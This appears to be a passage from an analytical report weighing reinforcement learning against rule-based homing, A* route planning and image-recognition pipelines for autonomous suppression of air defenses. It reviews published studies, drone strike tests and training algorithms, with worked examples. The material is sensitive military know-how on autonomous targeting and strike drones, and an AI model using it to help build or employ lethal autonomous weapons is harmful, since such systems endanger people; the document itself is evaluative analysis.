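Researchers have since applied these methods to simulated air combat, usually after simplifying the problem. Pierron and Lahire report that many earlier studies let the agent see everything, studies frequently match identical aircraft against each other, and many assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team.

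They don't give totals, but their table of 22 studies lists no use of radar in 11, one of which has no opponent to detect. Three more let the agent see its opponent perfectly and use radar only to lock on and guide missiles. None of the 22 has the agent suppress a missile site. Two include a "strike" task, but this means reaching a point while avoiding missiles.

These choices matter for SEAD. An agent that always sees its opponent has no reason to learn how to search, and one that trains against an identical aircraft learns nothing about an opponent that can switch off its radar and wait. Jamming is one of the advocates' main reasons for putting a policy on board, but a study with perfect radio links cannot show whether aircraft would still work together under jamming.

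Some researchers have tried to make sensing and communication more realistic. Bae and colleagues gave their agent a forward-facing radar whose errors grow with distance. Kong and colleagues limited radar range to 20 nautical miles and let teammates communicate only within 6,000 feet of each other. But in Bae's simulator, an agent could still detect opponents outside the radar's view under simplified visual rules.

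Secrecy makes the gap hard to close. Militaries usually classify the performance of their radars, so academics must use published figures or simulators that they cannot share. Only 6 of the 22 studies released their code. Pierron and Lahire single out WUKONG, a closed simulator used in several of the studies, because outsiders cannot check its assumptions. A military laboratory can use better data on its own side's radars, but it still depends on intelligence estimates for the enemy's.

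More realism also takes more computing time. A Lockheed Martin team that used a detailed model of F-16 flight needed up to a week to train the part of its program that chose between tactics, and nearly a month for the parts that flew the maneuvers, on a machine with 64 processor cores and eight graphics chips. Better graphics chips would not have helped much, because the flight simulation ran on ordinary processors and limited the speed of training. Bae's team needed 18 to 21 days for each type of agent. Both teams simulated one aircraft against one opponent, without a network of radars.

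### Too few missions, and why more simulation doesn't replace them

AlphaStar also had a large set of recorded human games to learn from, which SEAD lacks. Before any RL, it learned to imitate people from 971,000 games, and imitation alone put it above 84% of players. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without the human games was rated 149, below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" computer opponent. The full method was rated 1,540. An agent can sometimes manage without such recordings, as OpenAI Five did, but OpenAI Five had a reward designed by people who knew the game and a perfect copy of the game to practice in.

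No comparable archive of SEAD missions exists. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defenses by the standards of machine learning, and that virtually all of them succeeded. A learning program therefore has hardly any examples of failure.

A run of successes is also weak evidence that missions are safe. Suppose an air force has flown 20 similar missions without losing an aircraft. If the true chance of a loss on each mission is $q$, the chance of 20 safe missions is $(1-q)^{20}$. This stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 14%, so the record is consistent with losing an aircraft on one mission in seven. Commanders also choose the plans they think will work, so the record contains little about the plans they rejected, which an agent would need to compare with the chosen ones.

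Running more simulations reduces errors due to chance, but not errors in the simulator. In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft has picked up no radar signals and can fly directly to its target or take a detour. In the simulator, missile crews always switch on their radars when an aircraft approaches, so silence means the direct route is almost certainly clear. In reality, on 40% of such flights a crew is waiting on the direct route with its radar off, and it shoots down half the aircraft it meets.

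| Route | Survival in the simulator | Survival in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98% | 79% |
| Detour | 95% | 95% |

The real survival rate on the direct route is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 79%. After 100 simulated flights on each route, the standard error of the difference in survival is about 2.6 percentage points, so the direct route's 3-point simulated lead could be luck. After 10,000 flights on each, the standard error falls to about 0.26 points and luck can no longer explain the lead, so the agent becomes more certain that the direct route is safer, even though in reality it is not.

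Training makes a simulator's flaws worse than ordinary modeling errors, because the agent tries many behaviors and keeps whatever scores best. It therefore tends to drift toward situations in which the simulator makes success too easy. Something similar happened with OpenAI Five. In its early matches, each hero had a personal courier that opponents could not kill, while the normal game gave the whole team one that they could. OpenAI wrote that the constant deliveries of healing items led the program to develop its signature style of nonstop attack. In the normal game, a badly hurt hero would have had to retreat. OpenAI's staff knew the real rule, so they could restore it and have the program practice under it, but nobody can look up the rules that an enemy missile crew will follow.

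Engineers can vary a simulator's assumptions from run to run so that the agent doesn't rely on any one of them, but they can only vary the things they thought to include. Adding crews that stay silent would fix the example above, but it would complicate the simulation, and engineers would still have to guess how often crews stay silent. Gorton and colleagues cite an earlier survey, according to which realistic scenarios and simulations matter more to progress than elaborate neural networks. Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing a simulator's speed against its accuracy, since a slower one gives the agent less practice. In 2020 they could not say how much computing it would take to train dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

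## The case that other kinds of automation suit the task better

A third view is that simpler software can do most of the work of hunting radars and launchers, and that RL is at best an addition. Its attraction is that a drone that never trains in a simulator cannot learn the simulator's mistakes. Few people argue for it outright. It shows mainly in what armies use and companies test: hand-written rules, route planners, image recognition and, lately, large language models.

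### Homing on a known signal

The Harpy loitering munition, which Israel has had since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch, as TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes. Before launch, people choose the search area and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. The munition flies there and circles. If its receiver picks up a matching signal, the munition dives at the source. If the radar switches off in time, the munition can break off and resume circling. So people decide what kind of target to attack and roughly where, and the software selects the particular radar and when to hit it.

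None of this uses trial-and-error learning, and the design is about two decades older than DeepMind's Atari program. Homing on a transmitting radar involves no delayed feedback or unknown odds. The signal indicates the radar's type and direction, so the software can continuously measure the angle between the munition's heading and its target. Engineers can write the rule for reducing that angle once, and they can check the signal matching by playing recordings into the receiver.

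The rule is also easy to defeat in ways that its designers can predict. A munition that follows it has nothing to steer by when every radar is off, and a decoy that transmits the right signal looks like a target. Harop, a later munition from the same manufacturer, addresses the first weakness without any learning, by adding a camera and a human operator so that it can attack vehicles that aren't transmitting.

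### Finding a route with A*

Planning a path past known missile sites is harder than homing, because a turn that looks good now may lead somewhere dangerous. But if planners have a map of the threats, they don't need trial and error for this either. A standard method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which three researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. The planner divides the map into points and gives each leg between them a cost, such as minutes of flight plus a penalty for exposure to radar. It then scores every partial route:

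$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching point $n$, and $h(n)$ is an optimistic estimate of the cost from there to the destination. Straight-line flying time, ignoring danger, can serve as $h$. The planner always extends the partial route with the lowest $f$.

Suppose an aircraft can reach its destination by way of a valley, a ridge or the coast. These numbers are invented.

| First leg | Cost so far, $g$ | Optimistic estimate, $h$ | Total, $f$ | Real cost of the rest |
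|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 15 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Ridge | 20 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Coast | 25 | 30 | 55 | Never calculated |

The planner tries the valley first, because 25 is the lowest total, but the rest of that route passes a radar, which brings its full cost to 55. The ridge, at 35, is now the most promising, and its full cost comes to 40. The planner can stop there, because the coast route's estimate was already optimistic and the route cannot cost less than 55. On a map of any size, if $h$ never overestimates, the first complete route to reach the top of the list has the lowest cost.

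An RL agent offers no such guarantee after any practical amount of training. But the planner's guarantee holds only for the map and costs that people supplied. If the map omits a launcher, the planner will find the optimal route past the others without accounting for the missing one.

Someone also has to decide how many minutes of detour are worth taking to avoid a given exposure, and RL designers face the same difficulty when they set rewards. In *Route Planning Using Pattern Classification and Search Techniques*, Rouse used pilots' judgments to help with this. He built a prototype planner for air interdiction at the Air Force Institute of Technology, described each point on a grid by nine characteristics, and asked pilots to rate how desirable it would be to fly over a sample of the points. Machine learning can use human ratings like these, instead of trial and error, to rate the rest of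 the map, and an ordinary search can then find the route.

RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) compares AI planning with operations research (OR), the older discipline of solving planning problems with explicit mathematics. The researchers used RAND's own modeling software to plan a route for a group of aircraft entering defended airspace. They concluded, "Compared with OR approaches, AI typically performs worse." This did not surprise them, since OR is designed for such well-defined problems.

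The admission is more credible because it comes from people who want the technology to work. Li Ang Zhang, the lead author of RAND's 2020 experiments with jammers and strike aircraft, is one of the four authors. The admission also limits what those experiments show. Conventional planners work best on small, tidy missions simulated with complete information, so an RL agent that solves one has shown that it can learn, but not that the mission required RL.

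### Drones in current wars

Drones already attack air defenses. Russia and Ukraine have both used them against each other's radars and launchers since 2022. Israeli officials said that agents inside Iran used explosive drones against air-defense sites at the start of Israel's air campaign in June 2025. Much of the public evidence is video that the attacker chose to release, so it is a poor guide to how often such attacks fail.

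In most of these strikes, a person finds the target, or receives its position from a reconnaissance crew, and steers the drone through a video link. Jamming or terrain often breaks the link at the end of the flight. A press report reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes newer Ukrainian models that, once locked on a target, can chase and strike it with no further human involvement. A person still chooses the target, and the software steers the drone for the last part of the flight.

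The job resembles Harpy's, with a camera in place of the radar receiver. The software must track one object in the picture and turn toward it. No public account of these strikes appears to credit RL, which seems unlikely to add much to a few seconds of flight toward something already in view.

Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that shortages push America's rivals toward choices that make their weapons more lethal than Western procurement allows. His evidence includes strike data from the war on the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. He attributes the American gap in military AI to institutions rather than technology. If he's right, an air force that wants more capable drones soon would gain more from changing how it buys them than from a better learning algorithm.

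### The Bofors and Scaleout test

In a Swedish test in January 2026, software made more of the targeting decision. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors was developing a cheap loitering munition called ALMA, and Scaleout Systems, founded by Uppsala University researchers, supplied the onboard software. At a test range in Karlskoga, the drone found several objects in the snow, ranked an armored engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

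The drone "picked its own target", as headlines said, only in a narrow sense. According to Tom's Hardware, people had set the mission's parameters, which were to engage an armored engineering vehicle, and someone pressed a button to start. The software then selected the object that best fitted that description, located it and determined how to reach it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. TechRadar adds that the drone stayed connected throughout. The test therefore showed that the drone could do its own processing, but not how it would behave under jamming.

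Scaleout published a fuller account of its software in February. The flight it describes may be a different one, as Tom's Hardware believes, and it comes closer to SEAD because the drone was looking for a launcher, a radar vehicle and a command vehicle. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) breaks the job into stages:

- An image-recognition network finds vehicles in the camera picture and labels them by type.
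- Geometry turns each detection into a position on the ground, and averaging over many frames improves the estimate to within one or two meters.
- A weighted scoring formula ranks the vehicles.
- If the chosen vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
- A conventional feedback controller, of the kind that keeps a car at a set speed, steers the final approach.

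Only the first stage, recognition, is learned, and people label the examples. Ultralytics, which makes the image-recognition models, describes a system that guides non-specialists through reviewing and labeling the drone's pictures. Scaleout does not mention RL in its account. Recognition, target choice and steering all run without it, on a small computer that hobbyists can buy.

This is good evidence that ordinary software can detect a missile site's vehicles, at least when they sit in the open. It is weaker evidence that the software would work in war, because Scaleout gives no count of flights, misses or false alarms, and nobody was shooting at the drone or trying to fool it. The temperature was −18°C, and Scaleout says that heavy fog challenged its detection models. The company calls these conditions "arctic", though Karlskoga is about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle.

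The software also needs the right training pictures. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. He proposes retraining it with new data from the field, several times a day if necessary. So supervised learning has its own version of the simulator problem, because its training pictures may not match the battlefield. But engineers can collect real pictures much more easily than data from real missions.

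Tom's Hardware reports that no procurement order has followed, and Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* still describes ALMA as a concept.

### Scout AI's language models

Scout AI, an American startup founded in 2024, instead builds on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a demonstration at a closed site in central California. After someone entered a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) made a plan and passed parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and on drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up a truck.

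The order left the software less to decide than this suggests. According to *Scout AI demonstrates lethal AI controlled drones in California*, the order called for one ground vehicle and two drones to attack a truck 500 meters east of an airfield, so a person had already chosen the forces and the target. The software worked out the movements, found the truck and set off the charge without anyone intervening during the strike. An unarmed truck at a known spot is also a much easier target than a missile battery.

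It is unclear whether RL played a part. Jacobs does not mention it. Delimiter, a minor website, says that the core technology relies on "large language models and reinforcement learning techniques" but gives no source. The claim could easily be true but refer only to the RL that developers of language models commonly use late in training to improve the models' answers, which is very different from having an agent practice thousands of missions against simulated missile sites.

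A language model can turn a commander's ordinary sentence into tasks for several machines, which neither Harpy's rule nor A* can do. But it lacks the main advantage of those methods, which is that engineers can work out in advance what they will do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the United States needs experiments with such models to stay competitive. He also points out that it is hard to verify that they are reliable when similar civilian models fail at online shopping. Scout AI expects at least another year of development before its system is ready to deploy, and OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war* reports that the company plans to start with logistics.

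Other recent tests have put more drones under each person's command. In Florida, one operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets, according to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain in England. Neither announcement attributes the test's success to RL.

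### The advocates' reply

Advocates of RL can accept nearly all of this and still argue that these systems handle the easy part of the task. Harpy needs a transmitting radar, A* needs a map of the threats, and Scaleout's drone needs a visible vehicle, all of which a competent missile crew tries to deny an attacker.

A drone that loses sight of a launcher can follow a rule to fly back to where it last saw it, which is sensible if the launcher has just passed behind some trees. If the launcher left ten minutes ago, the drone has to choose between searching the nearby roads, waiting for a radar to switch on and saving its fuel for another target, and the results of that choice only become clear later. Engineers can write rules for this too, but they have to guess which rule works best. RL can help find out, provided that the simulated crews behave like real ones.

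Timing is a second difficulty. On a map of 10,000 squares, one aircraft has 10,000 possible positions, which A* can search in well under a second on an ordinary computer. Four aircraft have 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, combinations of positions, even without counting the choice of when a jammer should switch on. Conventional planners use shortcuts, such as planning for one aircraft at a time and fitting the others around it. The shortcuts work, but they usually give up the guarantee of finding the best plan, which was conventional planning's main advantage over RL.

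RL agents did learn this kind of cooperation in simple missions simulated by Zhang and colleagues, who expected trained agents to adapt fairly easily to changes in the number and positions of aircraft. Cooperation programmed by hand, however, has been demonstrated on real hardware. EurAsian Times' *Italian Firm, British Jets, ‘Game-Changing’ Technology & Deleted Tweets* describes how Leonardo, an Italian defense company, and the Royal Air Force used a swarm of small aircraft with jamming decoys to confuse radars standing in for enemy air defenses.

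 That the swarm's coordination was hand-written is only an inference, since nobody appears to have claimed that its aircraft learned it.

The best support for RL comes from the same RAND study that found AI planning worse. Scholl and colleagues concluded that AI can respond better when the situation changes, such as when an unexpected missile site appears, because operations research solves a fixed problem. An RL policy does most of its computing during training, so it can suggest a new route in seconds instead of minutes. They recommended using RL this way for uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the plans. Even a mediocre suggestion could keep an aircraft safe while people make a better plan with their usual tools.

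A conventional planner can also run again whenever the map changes. For one aircraft and a modest map, a fresh A* search is quick enough that training an RL agent in advance offers little benefit. Any advantage for RL has to come from larger problems with many aircraft, uncertain threats and little time, where simulators are slowest and least trustworthy. Running an RL system also takes expertise, and Scholl and colleagues warn that people unfamiliar with the field may not recognize bad behavior in an agent or know how to write a suitable reward.

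An air force can combine several methods. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, recommended reusing and combining algorithms according to what each can do. A drone could recognize vehicles with a network trained on labeled pictures, plan its route with A* and home in on its target with a fixed rule, while a learned policy set only when each aircraft in the group moved. The fair test of that policy would be to replace it with a good hand-written schedule, fly the same missions and compare the losses.

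## Whether agents learn to suppress missile sites in simulation

The fullest public test of RL on this mission appears to be the one RAND published in May 2020. It is old for the field, and RAND presented it as a prototype, so its results are weak evidence of what agents can do today. It is still worth examining in detail because Zhang and colleagues reported failures as well as successes, and some of the same difficulties recur in later papers.

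### From a line to a map

The researchers began with a one-dimensional problem, in which everything sits on a single line. Because attackers cannot fly around a missile site, their survival depends on distance and timing.

In an example with invented numbers, a missile site can hit aircraft up to 40 km away, while a strike aircraft must come within 30 km to fire. If the strike aircraft flies in alone, it spends the last 10 km under threat. The agent has to discover that a jammer, which cuts the site's reach to 20 km, removes this danger only if it starts working before the strike aircraft passes the 40 km mark. If the strike aircraft starts 100 km out and covers 10 km a minute, the jammer has six minutes to get into position.

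A person can solve this with a little arithmetic, but an RL agent has to find the answer through many attempts, most of which end with the loss of the strike aircraft. In a few, the jammer happens to be early enough and the attack succeeds. The agent then has to work out that the jammer contributed to the success, although it fired nothing. Pierron and Lahire list this problem, known as credit assignment, among the main difficulties of training several agents together.

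The two-dimensional problem put the aircraft, the missile site and a separate target on a flat map. This was more realistic, but it also let the aircraft fly around the site, which was impossible when they were on a line.

The agent trained on heavily simplified problems in AFGYM, a fast simulator. It had full information, so it never had to search for the site. The site never moved. Weapons never failed, so the agent got no practice at weighing a 10% risk of being hit against a 30% one. The first two assumptions remove the tactics real crews rely on most, driving off and staying silent until an aircraft is close.

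### How training can collapse

Two algorithms, A3C and proximal policy optimization (PPO), show how training can break down and how designers can make that less likely. Both are *actor-critic* methods, which train two things together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. After each action, the algorithm calculates an *advantage*, which measures how much better the result was than the critic expected. In its simplest form this is

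$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic values an aircraft's present position at 4 points. The aircraft turns left, earns nothing immediately, and reaches a position worth 6 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the advantage is 0 + 5.4 − 4, or 1.4. The turn went better than expected, so the algorithm makes it more likely next time. It does this by moving the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, in the direction

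$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second part of this expression is the direction that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. The network moves in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

DeepMind introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) in 2016. Several copies of the agent train at once in separate simulations, and each sends its corrections to a shared network without waiting for the others. This speeds up training and gives the network more varied experience.

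Its weakness is that the formula doesn't limit how large a correction can be. Both A3C and PPO are also *on-policy*, meaning they learn from what the current policy does. If one bad update sends every aircraft straight into the missile site's range, the next batch of experience is almost all losses. The agent then has few successes to learn from and may never recover. Zhang and colleagues warn that pure RL algorithms are prone to this kind of "learning collapse".

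PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, makes such updates less likely. It compares the new policy's probability of an action with the old policy's:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Training then maximizes the *clipped objective*:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy made the left turn 20% of the time. Raising the probability to 24% makes $\rho_t$ equal to 1.2 and the score for this action 1.2 × 1.4, or 1.68. Raising it to 60% would make $\rho_t$ equal to 3, but the clip would hold the score at 1.68. Going beyond 24% therefore doesn't increase the score until the agent has flown new missions with the updated policy.

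The formula takes the minimum so that training can correct updates that go wrong. For example, a change meant for some other situation might cut the probability of this good turn to 10%. The unclipped score would then be 0.5 × 1.4, or 0.7, and the clipped score would be 0.8 × 1.4, or 1.12. The formula uses the lower score, which still depends on the probability, so training can raise the probability again.

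The clip does not strictly limit how much an update can change the agent's behavior, because one network covers every situation and an update that seems modest in one can have a large effect in another. PPO therefore makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

### Avoiding a site or removing it

An agent that has to hit a separate target can succeed by avoiding the missile site. That may satisfy a commander who wants only that target hit, but the next aircraft will still face a working missile site. A study of suppression should therefore count the sites the agent destroyed or silenced separately from the missions it completed.

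Avoidance is also easy in a problem as simple as RAND's, where the agent knew the location of a fixed site. A hand-written rule that keeps the agent outside a circle around the site should do well, as should A*. A high success rate on such a map would not count in favor of RL without a comparison with one of those methods.

On-policy learning can also push an agent toward avoidance. Suppose that early in training a detour works half the time, while an attack on the site works one time in twenty. The algorithm makes detours more common, and soon the agent hardly ever attacks the site. It then gets almost no practice at attacking, even if a practiced attack would eventually be worth more. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the reward can change an agent's behavior drastically, often in unexpected ways.

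In RAND's simulations, strike aircraft learned to exploit the effects of a jammer or decoy on the missile site without hand-written timing. This supports the advocates' case, but how strongly depends on how varied the starting positions were. If the positions are fixed, an agent can succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves, such as sending the decoy ahead for two minutes and then turning right. Varied positions are a more relevant test because real missions don't start from the same positions each time, so the agent needs a rule that accounts for where everything is.

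The same test would show whether RAND was right to expect trained agents to cope with such changes. Zhang and colleagues recommended that future work focus on robust multi-agent algorithms, so they did not consider the problem solved.

Finally, the researchers moved from AFGYM to AFSIM, the more detailed military simulator. They showed that this could be done but unfortunately did not measure how well the agent performed there. Moving between simulators is a cheap way to prepare for moving to an aircraft. They could have run one trained policy a thousand times in each simulator and compared the success rates. A sharp fall in AFSIM would have suggested that the agent had learned shortcuts that work only in AFGYM.

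### Two later studies that use the name SEAD

Garcia (2025) used AFSIM itself in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Maneuvering and Firing Decisions in SEAD Operations*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. An uncrewed aircraft decides how to maneuver and when to fire in three SEAD operations of increasing difficulty. The simulator models motion in six degrees of freedom (position in three directions and rotation about three axes). The learning method is again actor-critic.

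Garcia models the problem as a continuous-time Markov decision process, so decisions don't have to come at fixed intervals. Strictly, a problem with a hidden launcher would call for a partially observable Markov decision process. But researchers often use the simpler term for both, so Garcia's choice suggests but doesn't prove that no launchers are hidden from the agent.

The thesis looks for "emergent" behavior, meaning tactics that nobody programmed, and according to its abstract, part of the work was tuning the training to make such behavior more likely. This is a reasonable way to explore, but a researcher who tries many settings and picks out the runs that look clever will pick some that look clever only by chance. The abstract gives no success rate, baseline or test on unfamiliar scenarios. The thesis is therefore good evidence that researchers can now attempt this kind of training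 with a detailed military simulator, but weak evidence that the agents succeed.

A Chinese paper from the same spring, *Autonomous Task Planning of Intelligent Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* (2025), describes its subject as SEAD by a swarm of stealth drones. Its scenario begins after the swarm has broken through the enemy's dense defenses and passed most of the missile sites. The drones must then find and hit moving ground vehicles before time runs out.

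The paper handles information much better than RAND did. Each drone detects vehicles only within the range of its radar or camera, and it receives the positions of other drones only within radio range. The simulator adds random errors to both kinds of information. No central commander assigns the targets. The vehicles can observe the whole map, and they keep moving and scatter to avoid attack. They follow rules that experts wrote in advance, so a swarm could learn to exploit those particular rules.

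The drones learn with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG's actor picks one exact value for each control, here an acceleration and two rates of turn, whereas PPO's actor gives a probability for each possible action. DDPG's critic then estimates how good the choice is. Pierron and Lahire explain that DDPG can reuse stored experience from earlier policies, so it gets more out of each simulated flight. According to the paper's abstract, learning lets the swarm show "a higher level of intelligence", but the abstract gives no success rate or baseline to support this.

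### A learned enemy that won 91% of the time

The strongest published figure comes from a British project for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Chance, Pender and colleagues at Frazer-Nash Consultancy described it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, published by NATO's science organization. They wanted to warn military planners about what an opponent might do, and they trained an RL agent to control the opponent's side, called Red by military custom. The planner's own side was called Blue.

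In their main scenario, Blue's tanks and other armor advance on two bridges, protected by six missile systems and four fighters. Red has three strike aircraft, four fighters, four aircraft for suppressing air defenses and one for electronic warfare, plus some ground units and a frigate. To win, Red has to stop the armor before it captures the bridges. The simulation covers one hour in ten-second steps. At each step, every Red unit either moves 2 km in one of four directions or uses its weapon or countermeasure.

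Chance and colleagues trained Red with PPO over 17,587 campaigns, then ran 200 evaluation campaigns, in which Red won 91% of the time. A plan written by a human user won 27% of the time. The standard error on the 91% is about 2 points, so random variation cannot explain the gap. Training and evaluation together took about 16 hours on a single rented cloud machine. RAND had worried in 2020 about how much computing a realistic mission would need. This scenario was simplified, but it included far more than one aircraft, one decoy and one site.

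Red won by stopping the armor. The researchers did not report how many missile systems Red destroyed, or how often. In one of the campaigns they replayed, Red attacked the air defenses first and the armor afterward. Its suppression aircraft waited at the edge of the missiles' range until they could all attack together, while Red protected its strike aircraft. This looks like learned suppression rather than just a detour around the missiles. The agent also had a direct incentive to attack the missile systems, because it earned a point for destroying any Blue unit, including a missile system.

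The criterion for winning ignored Red's own losses. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that a real commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable. This matters less for their purpose, because a planner wants to know about a dangerous attack even if the enemy would probably not risk it. An air force that wanted to use the same policy for its own aircraft would need to know how many it would lose.

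Red had less information than in RAND's study, but more than it first appears. Its units had no built-in view of the whole map and depended on their sensors and radio links. A distant sensor contact might reveal only that something was there, while a better one revealed what it was and which side it belonged to. But Red also had a reconnaissance satellite that periodically observed every unit, so no missile system could stay hidden for long. Impressively, the agent learned to use fighters to protect the satellite's ground station from a Blue strike aircraft, because it did better while the data kept arriving. Observations of other units also included their remaining ammunition, which a real pilot would be unlikely to know about a missile battery.

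The simulator, RET, was moderately detailed, with generic equipment and no fuel, fatigue or maintenance. The team ran a second scenario in Command: Modern Operations, a more detailed commercial wargame that several armed forces use. Red had to defend a stretch of coast against tanks and a frigate. Blue had no missile sites on land and followed a fixed plan, so the scenario was not SEAD. But the experiment dealt with a problem that also arises in SEAD, where an agent must find a long series of useful actions even though success is rare.

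The researchers addressed this by rewarding *curiosity*. A second neural network predicts what will happen next, and the agent earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Unfamiliar situations are hard to predict, so the bonus encourages the agent to explore them. As the network improves, the bonus for familiar situations shrinks. An agent that received both this bonus and the reward designed for the mission won 85% of its campaigns. It outperformed agents that had only the mission reward by 18% and agents that had only the curiosity bonus by 14%. Curiosity alone therefore did slightly better than the mission reward, even though it gives no points for winning.

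The extra detail slowed training, which ran at 85 steps per second in the commercial wargame and 735 in RET, partly because the team ran 128 copies of RET at once and only three of the wargame. The coastal scenario took more than twice as long to train, for about a quarter as many steps. A missile scenario with realistic radars would be slowed in the same way, which helps explain why this one used the simpler simulator.

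### How much a baseline can hide

The 27% figure comes from comparing the agent with a single human plan, which Chance and colleagues describe only as user-defined. They don't say how experienced its author was or whether the author could revise it. The agent had thousands of attempts at the same scenario. A person who could run a plan fifty times, see where it failed and change it would surely do better than one who had to write it without feedback. It is unknown how the agent would do against a good planner with access to the simulator.

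Ganger and Leal (2022), in *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments*, give an unusually clear example of how little a weak opponent can reveal. Working at the American defense company General Dynamics, they built a small board game about electronic warfare. Two sides move units around a grid, pass information over a few radio channels and jam each other. The side that delivers more information wins. The game has no missile sites, and both players can see everything.

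Three agents trained separately with the AlphaZero method, using self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. In testing, they played against a hand-written program and against each other, with ten games for each pairing on each side of the board.

| Agent | Wins against the hand-written program | Wins against the other two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| Agent 2 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
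| Agent 3 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

Agent 3 won every game against the program but lost every game against the other agents. The program was easy to beat because it sent only the information carried by an aircraft, which was worth two points. A command post held information worth another five points, which a better player could relay through the aircraft. Ganger and Leal say that the program was relatively weak and that beating it does not prove an agent's strategy is good.

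The three agents were also trained with the same method and the same amount of practice, yet one performed far worse. Chance and colleagues report a 91% win rate for a single trained agent in their missile scenario. Repeating the training several times would show whether 91% is typical or lucky.

The game did produce a small example of the deception that Roper hoped for. In a simpler version, the agents learned to set a sender and a receiver to different channels, then switch both to whichever channel the opponent had not jammed. Nobody had programmed this trick, but it depends on the rule that a jammer can block only one channel at a time, and a real jammer may not be so limited.

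### Practice maps and new maps

Image-recognition software can memorize the pictures it is trained on, so developers routinely keep some pictures out of the training set to test it. Researchers studying SEAD could do the same with maps. For example, they could generate 1,000 arrangements of missile sites, terrain and starting positions, train the agent on 800 and report its success on the other 200. If the agent did much better on the 800, that would mean it had partly memorized them.

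Chance and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. Their missile scenario has one starting arrangement, and they list making the tool more general as future work. This limitation matters less for the use they have in mind, in which a planner describes a scenario, the software trains an agent for it, and the planner studies what the agent does. If the scenario changes, the planner can train another agent. Training takes sixteen hours, which is a tolerable wait for a staff preparing an operation several days ahead.

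It is far too long for an aircraft that has just met an unexpected missile site, which is the situation where Scholl and colleagues thought RL might do better than conventional planning. To do better there, a single policy has to work on maps it did not train on. A 91% win rate from one starting arrangement cannot show whether a policy can do that.

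## Whether skills learned in simulation hold up in real aircraft

An agent that wins in a simulator may do worse on a real aircraft, because every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, such as the drag or the delay before the aircraft responds to a command. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. Nobody appears to have published a test of a simulator-trained SEAD agent on a real aircraft. The best public record concerns dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft, which American researchers moved from a simulated competition in 2020 to a real jet in 2022. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that work starts with dogfights because pilots have to master basic maneuvers before they move on to missions such as suppressing air defenses.

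### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before putting any software on an aircraft, DARPA wanted to know whether it could learn to dogfight. Eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to major defense contractors, entered the agency's AlphaDogfight Trials, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes these opponents, which ranged from an aircraft that only flew straight ahead to an agent trained by self-play.

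Each fight put one simulated F-16 against another for up to five minutes, and the agents adjusted the controls 50 times a second. The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and pointing within 1° of it. The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet, so a shot from 500 feet did twice as much damage as one from 1,750 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet.

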